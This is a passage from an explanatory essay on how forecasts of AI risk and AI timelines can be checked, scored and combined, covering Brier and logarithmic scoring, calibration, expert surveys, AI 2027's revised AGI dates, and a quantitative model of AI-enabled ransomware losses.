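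The probabilities are also hard to check because each depends on one of two policy scenarios. Saeri and colleagues do not say how likely either scenario is, so the estimates are projections even though they are expressed as probabilities. Somebody checking them in 2030 would first have to establish which scenario the world had followed. The US suspension of access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 was arguably a new measure against AI risk, in which case the business-as-usual scenario stopped applying less than a year into the five-year period. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the pragmatic mitigations scenario short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

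The Forecasting Research Institute made a question about democracy easier to check by using a published index that classifies countries by type of government. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest would be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Anyone with the index could check the number, but they could not tell from it whether AI had contributed to the change or whether the change was permanent.

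Saeri and colleagues wanted to rank risks, and a ranking can be useful even if all the probabilities are too high. The ranking would be less reliable if experts found some harms easier to put a price on than others, which Saeri and colleagues consider possible. Different people also rated different risks, and the uncertainty ranges at the top of the ranking overlap heavily: 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. The study is therefore stronger evidence that specialists are worried about both risks than that one is worse than the other.

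### Adding up the risks

Readers do not have to wait until 2030 to check whether the probabilities make sense together. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six each have a 5% chance. If the risks were independent, meaning that one catastrophe made the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of avoiding all 24 would be the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

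chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) = 1 − (0.150 × 0.735) ≈ 0.89

Using minimum figures, the result is about 89%. It rises to about 93% with the published values for the five most severe risks. Few people who read that 18 risks have a 10% chance of catastrophe would realise that this might make catastrophe nearly certain.

But the risks are not independent. An AI system that helped terrorists make a biological weapon would fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as the authors note. If its developer had rushed the release to beat a rival and regulators had failed to intervene, the same attack could also fall under competitive dynamics and governance failure. The calculation treats this one attack as four separate chances of disaster.

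Risks can also rise and fall together without overlapping. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and each of the 18 larger risks has a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe if it advances quickly and a 1% chance if it advances slowly. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 57%, compared with 85% if the risks were independent, because most of the catastrophes happen when AI advances quickly.

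The study's figures are not enough to determine how far the total should fall. The total would be 21.5%, the highest single figure, if every other catastrophe happened only together with the most likely one, and it could approach 100% if catastrophes rarely coincided. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. They could not have calculated it from the averages, because a different group of experts rated each risk. They would have had to ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

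Even 21.5% is high compared with other expert estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance by 2031, or 25% if the experts did not mean the one-in-four chance to be conditional on the event happening.

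Any single event that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion would also meet this much lower threshold. The Delphi panel may therefore have been counting accumulated losses or harms such as damage to democracy and privacy, or it may have been more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues argue that their figures agree with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is weak support, since any figure from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%.

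### Two dates for nearly the same event

The effect of wording is easier to measure when researchers put similar questions to similar people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

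The combined survey answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every job only by 2116, 69 years later. These answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although both questions included the instruction to "think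 feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review for RAND, where they describe the 2116 estimate as requiring "economic deployment".

A second comparison kept the definition the same and changed only the form of the question. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked when the event would become that likely. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the event was by then. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Respondents were assigned at random, so the form of the question almost certainly caused the difference. The researchers do not know which form is more accurate, and they gave both equal weight to get the 2047 estimate.

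These answers show what AI researchers thought in autumn 2023. Only a year earlier, the answer to the same question had been 2060. According to Sarma and colleagues, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* did not publish the survey until October 2025, and in early 2026 they still called it the most recent large survey of its kind. A reader who goes by the publication date could mistake the survey for current opinion, and it is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

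The survey would also be difficult to score, because its questions were about when things would become feasible. An individual task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The combined estimate for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years. A solution by AI would prove that the task had become feasible, but not when. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) instead asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by specified dates. People could disagree about what counts as substantial assistance, but the date a solution was published can be compared with the dates in the question.

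### Extinction

The same standard is much harder to meet for questions about human extinction. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. The question is due to resolve in June 2101, when few of its 241 forecasters will be alive. But it has a defined event, threshold and date, and survivors could in principle count the population.

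No one would survive complete extinction to record it, so people can only ever see a question about it resolve as "no", and that outcome is very weak evidence about who was right. A forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance would get a Brier score of 0.01, and one who gave it a 0.1% chance would get 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, although the first forecaster thought extinction a hundred times more likely. An earlier deadline would bring the "no" sooner but wouldn't make it more informative.

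Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, however the question is written. It would be unreasonable to dismiss a paper on extinction for that reason, but its main estimate is still untested. Authors can define the distant event clearly and also ask about nearer events, chosen as signs of the long-term risk.

Authors are responsible, however, for vague definitions. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk of advanced AI causing something "as bad as human extinction" at 10% or higher. One respondent might count a permanent dictatorship as that bad, while another might count only the death of everyone. If such a dictatorship arose, they could disagree about whether the outcome had occurred.

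## Calibration and track records

Forecasts over a series of questions are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. A single question is not enough to judge a forecaster, however clearly it resolves.

### Calibration and discrimination

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions, 40 of which resolve "yes".

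- Anna says 40% every time.
- Ben says 70% on 50 questions, 35 of which resolve "yes", and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which resolve "yes".
- Clara says 60% on each of the 40 questions that resolve "yes" and 50% on each of the 60 that resolve "no".

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide which events to prepare for, because he gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Statisticians call this discrimination. Clara discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated: the events she put at 60% always happened, and the ones she put at 50% never did. Someone who knew her habits could convert her numbers into excellent forecasts, but a reader who took them at face value would learn almost nothing. A panel of AI experts could likewise rank dangers correctly by likelihood and still give each one far too high a probability.

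### Two ways to keep score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed in the version used here so that lower is better.

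| Forecast | Outcome | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 = 0.223 |
| 0.3 | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 |
| 0.1 | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 |
| Average | | 0.047 | 0.228 |

Someone who said 50% to all three questions would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693. Some papers use the IARPA tournament's 0-to-2 scale, which doubles every Brier score. On that scale, the forecasts in the table score 0.093 and a constant 50% scores 0.5. A score of 0.2 is therefore mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale but good on the 0-to-2 scale, so readers have to check which scale a paper uses.

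Under both rules, forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but says q, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 50%. The 0.21 is unavoidable given their belief, and the extra 0.04 comes from reporting a different probability.

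Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster had almost ruled out. If one person gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores would be almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 13.8. A person who gave it 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later successes could not offset.

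The Brier score also splits exactly into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on how the questions resolved. It is the share that resolved "yes" times the share that resolved "no", or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the example. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall rate of 40%.

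| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| Clara | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.214 |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this partition in 1973, and people who test language models as forecasters still cite it, as in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). If a paper reports only a Brier score, readers can't tell whether its forecasters resemble Anna or Clara. They need the forecasts themselves, or at least a table of how often events happened at each stated probability.

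### What papers offer as a track record

A paper on AI risk can support its probabilities with its authors' forecasting records. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might surpass people within a few years, and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* supports this with the records of two team members. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting contest run by RAND, and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 that, according to the post, reads like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. The contest ranking is the better evidence because it is based on scores, while the assessment of the 2021 scenario is the impression of one reader, Scott Alexander, who is a co-author of *AI 2027*.

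If experts have no track record, researchers can create a small one with practice questions. They ask the experts questions in their own field that the researchers can already answer or will be able to answer within months, and score the responses before relying on the experts' views about the distant future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend something similar in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Drawing on research into expert judgement, they argue that people judge well when tasks repeat and feedback comes quickly, and that AI predictors, who have neither, should train on related tasks that provide feedback. It is uncertain how far the skill would carry over. Sarma and colleagues point out that a person may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a given test by next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general.

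Researchers can test a mathematical forecasting model on past data. They could, for example, fit a curve to the OECD's counts of AI incidents up to 2022 and compare its predictions with the counts for 2023 and 2024. But knowledge of the outcome can influence the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when researchers ask a language model to "predict" events that are already over. If a company shut down in 2024, journalists wrote little about it in 2025, so anyone who builds questions from 2025 news will rarely ask about that company, even though forecasters in 2024 could reasonably have faced many questions about its future. The test questions are then a biased sample of what people would have asked at the time.

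Search engines leak later information in subtler ways. In one of the paper's examples, a search restricted to older pages returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the riot at the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed at the time of the test. People who build their own models face a similar problem, because they know what happened last year and can keep adjusting the model until it "predicts" those events. Success on data that arrived after publication is much stronger evidence.

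Many papers provide no calibration evidence or track record. The fourteen "super-forecasts" about cybersecurity had no track record behind them, and neither did the 272-expert Delphi study, which openly states this.

### Seventy years of dates for human-level AI

The longest record in the field is of predicted dates for machines matching human intelligence. Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 published predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range and the 50% point if the author gave probabilities. He and Kaj Sotala classified 62 of them as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert.

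Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by fifty years or more about when human-level AI would arrive. When two predictions are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so the disagreement is evidence of poor accuracy even before such AI arrives. Expert predictions also resembled those of journalists and other amateurs. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and slightly more of the non-expert ones (13 of 33) put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check during most of the predictor's career. The data did not support another theory, that people expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

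Fifteen predictions had dates that had already passed, and their waiting times followed the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weak because they made it by looking at graphs and had only 15 expired predictions. The database also can't be used to measure calibration, because it contains one year per prediction and no probabilities. Sarma and colleagues still cited the analysis in 2026. Its results are a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently names a year, but they provide little evidence about the skill of people who forecast today with better data.

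Track records that forecasters compile themselves can be inaccurate. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the predictions in inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

The old failures were all predictions that AI would arrive sooner than it did, but most recent errors underestimate its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September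 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd is frank about his own forecasts. He gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, a forecast that will get a Brier score of 0.86 if the September solution holds up. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted far slower progress than occurred.

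These misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than their number suggests, because they were not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The speed-up did last, so one mistaken assumption made several forecasts wrong. Still, a reader can't correct today's forecasts by assuming that AI forecasters always predict dates that are too early.

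### Inflated estimates of rare events

A forecaster who exaggerates small risks might go undetected even with a long and honest track record. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument about forecasts of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reason that such forecasts have no past cases or tested theory to draw on, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. A forecaster could answer that people should trust that judgement because it has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this answer for three reasons, apart from their argument about political legitimacy.

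Critics of relying on track records argue that a forecaster's success on other topics may not show skill at forecasting AI risk. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection with aliens. These critics also argue that long-range forecasts take too long to check. Their boldest claim is that a track record can't distinguish a forecaster who puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1% from one who estimates it correctly.

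Narayanan and Kapoor demonstrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always states it, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but by their calculation it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show this from their scores with 95% confidence under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

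The trillion can be checked. Call G's minimum a, so a = 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below a, and in those cases, by the formula for the cost of misstating a belief, G's expected score is worse by (a − p)². Averaging over all questions gives the expected gap:

average gap = ∫₀ᵃ (a − p)² dp = a³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

This gap is tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions. If F and G answer different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume, each must answer nearly two trillion for the gap to be detectable, so their figure is right under that assumption.

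Forecasters in tournaments, however, usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers, and get identical scores, whenever the true probability was 1% or more. The luck of getting easy or hard questions would cancel out. What remains is the variation in the difference between their scores, and its variance is only about a⁴/3. A gap stands out at the one-sided 95% level when it reaches 1.645 standard errors, which requires:

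number of questions = 1.645² × (a⁴/3) ÷ (a³/3)² ≈ 8.1/a² ≈ 81,000

If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, F and G differ on every question, and the same calculation gives 8.1/a, or about 800.

| Set-up | Questions needed under the Brier score |
|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | Nearly 2 trillion each |
| Both answer the same questions | About 81,000 |
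| Both answer the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 800 |

The two smaller figures are slightly optimistic because they rely on the bell curve, which fits badly when only about four of the rare events are likely to happen in either set. A more exact calculation gives about 100,000 and 1,000. A lead after ten or twenty rare-event questions would not be evidence that F is the better forecaster. F would probably be ahead only because none of the events had happened yet, and someone who said 0% to everything would be even further ahead.

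Real forecasters also disagree about ordinary events, and those disagreements would hide a gap as small as this one, so a realistic test would have to focus on rare events. But detecting the most worrying case, in which a forecaster exaggerates by several orders of magnitude, requires neither a rival forecaster nor a scoring rule. Suppose G assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were correct, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none happened, that would be fair evidence that G's 1% was too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

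Their conclusion about extinction still holds, because nobody can ask 300 separate questions about whether humanity will die out and count the answers. Researchers could ask about hundreds of other rare events, such as coups in stable democracies, but this would be a large undertaking, since IARPA's whole tournament had just over 500 questions on all subjects. Even a forecaster who did well would have shown skill only at forecasting rare events of that kind. Coups have happened many times, so forecasters can start from a past rate, and a good record on them is limited evidence of skill at forecasting a danger that has no precedent.

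Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring can push estimates upwards. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalises a missed rare event so heavily, a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk does best to choose the high end of the range. This overstates the effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. Under either rule, the answer with the best expected score is the average, about 0.34%. That is 34 times the middle value, but it isn't an exaggeration, since events fitting that description would happen about 0.34% of the time. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the rule favours the average, and suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a belief.

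### Changing a date and being scored on it

Some AI forecasters keep another kind of public record by announcing each change to their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, does this unusually well. The table gives the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row subtracts the year and a half announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

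| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Some newspapers exaggerated the 2025 delay by comparing the year in the title of *AI 2027* with newer medians or model outputs. That year was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were later because they thought AGI might take much longer. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years during 2025, from 2028 to 2030.

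In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates slightly closer again. A much larger change followed in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The main reason given was an estimate by METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

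These revisions respond to new evidence, but scoring a forecast requires an outcome, which does not exist yet for AGI. A revision made for good reasons can still make a forecast less accurate. If AGI arrives in 2027, the date Kokotajlo held in 2023 will turn out to have been better than the one he held in late 2025, when he had two more years of evidence. Even then, a median date alone would reveal little about skill, because it amounts to a 50% forecast that the event will happen by that date, which scores 0.25 whether or not it does. The November forecast is more informative, because anyone can score 35% or 65% at the start of 2028, but it will still be a single question.

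The group's forecasts of nearer events have come closer to being scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what happened in its first year. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had expected. Overall, they judged that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

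Publishing every prediction and result in a spreadsheet makes the authors accountable. But the pace they report is not a probability score, because the scenario gives a single value for each date with no range of uncertainty. Readers therefore can't tell whether a miss of ten percentage points was within what the authors expected. The result also depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75%, but the authors, who were grading themselves, chose a less flattering method that gives roughly 65%.

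Their mathematical model did state probabilities, and one of them appears to have been badly wrong in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 that month. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that the factor is now about 1.7. If so, the forecast's Brier score is above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

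The outcome is less certain than that number makes it look. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its figure of about 80% for AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless treated the result as a failure and looked for its causes. They also produced a new forecast by keeping only the runs of the model that matched METR's estimate. Agreement with that estimate is therefore no longer evidence for the model, and the next test will need data that the forecasters have not yet seen.

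Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the phrase more precisely, so that people could later check the prediction, and put the chance at around 6%. A 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0036 if the deadline passes without such an AI, and 0.88 if the AI arrives in time.

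## Combining many judgements

Hardly anyone who estimates AI risk has a track record on such questions, so researchers often ask several people and combine their answers. The combined estimate can be more accurate than most of the individual ones, but only if people make different mistakes. The estimate also depends on the rule used to combine the answers, which can change it severalfold.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

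Suppose five analysts estimate how many companies in a country last year suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The true number is 100, and the analysts say 70, 85, 95, 110 and 140. Their estimates are off by 20 on average, but the mean is exactly 100 because the low guesses offset the high ones, though real errors rarely cancel out so completely.

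Now suppose all five analysts start from the same police database, which misses half the attacks. Every estimate falls by half, so the mean falls to 50. Asking a hundred more analysts who use the same database would not correct this error.

If each person's typical error is s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the mean of n people is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

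| Correlation between errors | Mean of 5 people | Mean of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 45% of one person's error | 10% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 95% |

If panel members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of judgements leaves about 71% of one person's typical error. Researchers can seldom measure this correlation for AI risk, because they would need to know the right answers. Discussion between panel members can raise or lower the correlation. It may expose one person's misreading or lead everyone to adopt a confident colleague's mistake.

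### Same answers, different headlines

Imagine that five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% |
| Mean, with 60% of the weight on the expert who said 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.2% |

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by five. The expert who said 20% accounts for 4 of the mean's 5.3 percentage points. The median is the middle estimate, and it would stay at 1% even if that expert had said 90%.

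The geometric mean of odds works with ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

combined odds = (0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.01010 × 0.05263 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0146

combined probability = 0.0146 ÷ 1.0146 ≈ 1.4%

This rule treats the steps from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 9% as about equal, so it suits combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Its weakness is that a single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate 0%.

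Weighting by past accuracy gives more influence to people who have scored well on earlier questions. In the table, the expert who said 0.5% has the best record and gets 60% of the weight, while the others get 10% each. If the expert who said 20% had the best record instead, the combined estimate would be 12.7%.

Forecasters sometimes "extremise" a combined estimate, pushing it away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, a combined 70% becomes 78%, and the 1.4% in the example becomes 0.2%. They do this because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. If five people have five different reasons to think an event unlikely, the group has a stronger case than any member. But if all five read the same article, the adjustment only adds false confidence. Tournament organisers can tune the power on questions that have already resolved, but there are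 no such questions for an unprecedented disaster.

No rule is right for every case. If exactly one of the five experts is correct and nobody knows which, the mean is the right answer. If all five are estimating from the same evidence with some error, the median or the geometric mean of odds is usually more sensible, because one extreme estimate moves it less. Either choice is defensible, but if authors report only the result, one can write that "experts put the risk at 5%" and another "1%", and readers cannot tell that both figures come from the same answers.

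The 272-expert Delphi study reported means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. The Delphi panel may therefore look more pessimistic partly because a few very high answers raised its means.

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

In December 2025, a team led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI published a far more explicit calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The team writes that its way of turning benchmark scores into estimates can "be considered a type of forecasting", but warns readers not to treat the results as "a forecast or a prediction of real risk levels".

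These two statements are compatible because one describes the procedure and the other describes the output. The results are projections because the calculations assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system and that defenders do not improve their defences in response.

Every model multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

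The researchers start with a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. In their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives total losses of about $102 million a year.

Even the number of groups depends on a series of judgements. Murray and colleagues assume 700 gangs that rent ransomware from larger operators, and treat about 200 of these as teams of roughly ten people. They then keep the 40% that attack businesses of the right size, the 40% of those that both steal and lock data, and the 29% of those that break in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. As a check, they calculate that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before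 costs, which they consider plausible.

The researchers also multiply probabilities to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. An attacker has to get into the network, run malicious software, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and so on, and failure at any step ends the attack. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, so the researchers can multiply these probabilities even though the steps are related.

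The calculation accounts for AI capability through two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned their discoverers rewards. For each of a series of increasingly difficult tasks, experts estimate what value each factor would take if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve.

Murray and colleagues then improvised a way to place a real AI system on that scale. The best system they found had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. They acknowledge that this procedure is imperfect.

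Some links between the benchmarks and real crime are also weak. The researchers use Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, reasoning that its encryption puzzles provide some evidence of how well attackers can lock files. They concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. Each expert is equally likely to be picked. This aggregation rule is clearly stated, and it has the advantage of preserving each expert's optimism or pessimism across all the factors.

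The results are very uncertain. In estimates from simulated experts, the most likely total for ransomware against smaller businesses, using the AI of late 2025, was about $103 million a year, with a 5th percentile of $9 million and a 95th percentile of $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues compare means to report how much AI raises the risk. In the results from human experts, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so the choice between mean and median matters here, just as it did with five numbers.

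Multiplication also magnifies shared errors. If every expert overestimates each of eight factors by 10%, the final figure will be about 2.1 times the correct value (1.1⁸), and adding more experts with the same bias will not reduce the error.

### Nine experts out of 43

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against smaller businesses. That model has ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again.

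Several of these practices come from forecasting tournaments. Malcolm Murray, the paper's lead author, scored in the top 2% in the third season of the Good Judgment Project, according to Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*. He says he brought principles from that work into his Delphi studies, such as having participants write down their reasons, read one another's and update their views. Superforecasters also ran the workshop. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that experts receive advice on forecasting and do simple calibration exercises.

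This is much closer to forecasting practice than the fourteen "super-forecasts" about cybersecurity. But Murray's own tournament record doesn't show that the nine experts are well calibrated, or that the model multiplies the right factors.

The panel made some visible mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. With equal weighting, each of these experts supplies about a ninth of the simulated results.

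The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as someone who takes disagreement seriously might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This measures how experts respond to disagreement, but it can't establish that they are well calibrated. Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts might be far from the true value.

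Researchers outside this team report the same difficulty. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Murray, draw on a workshop with 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They report no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and they say that well-calibrated estimates from specialists are hard to obtain.

### Five personas played by one model

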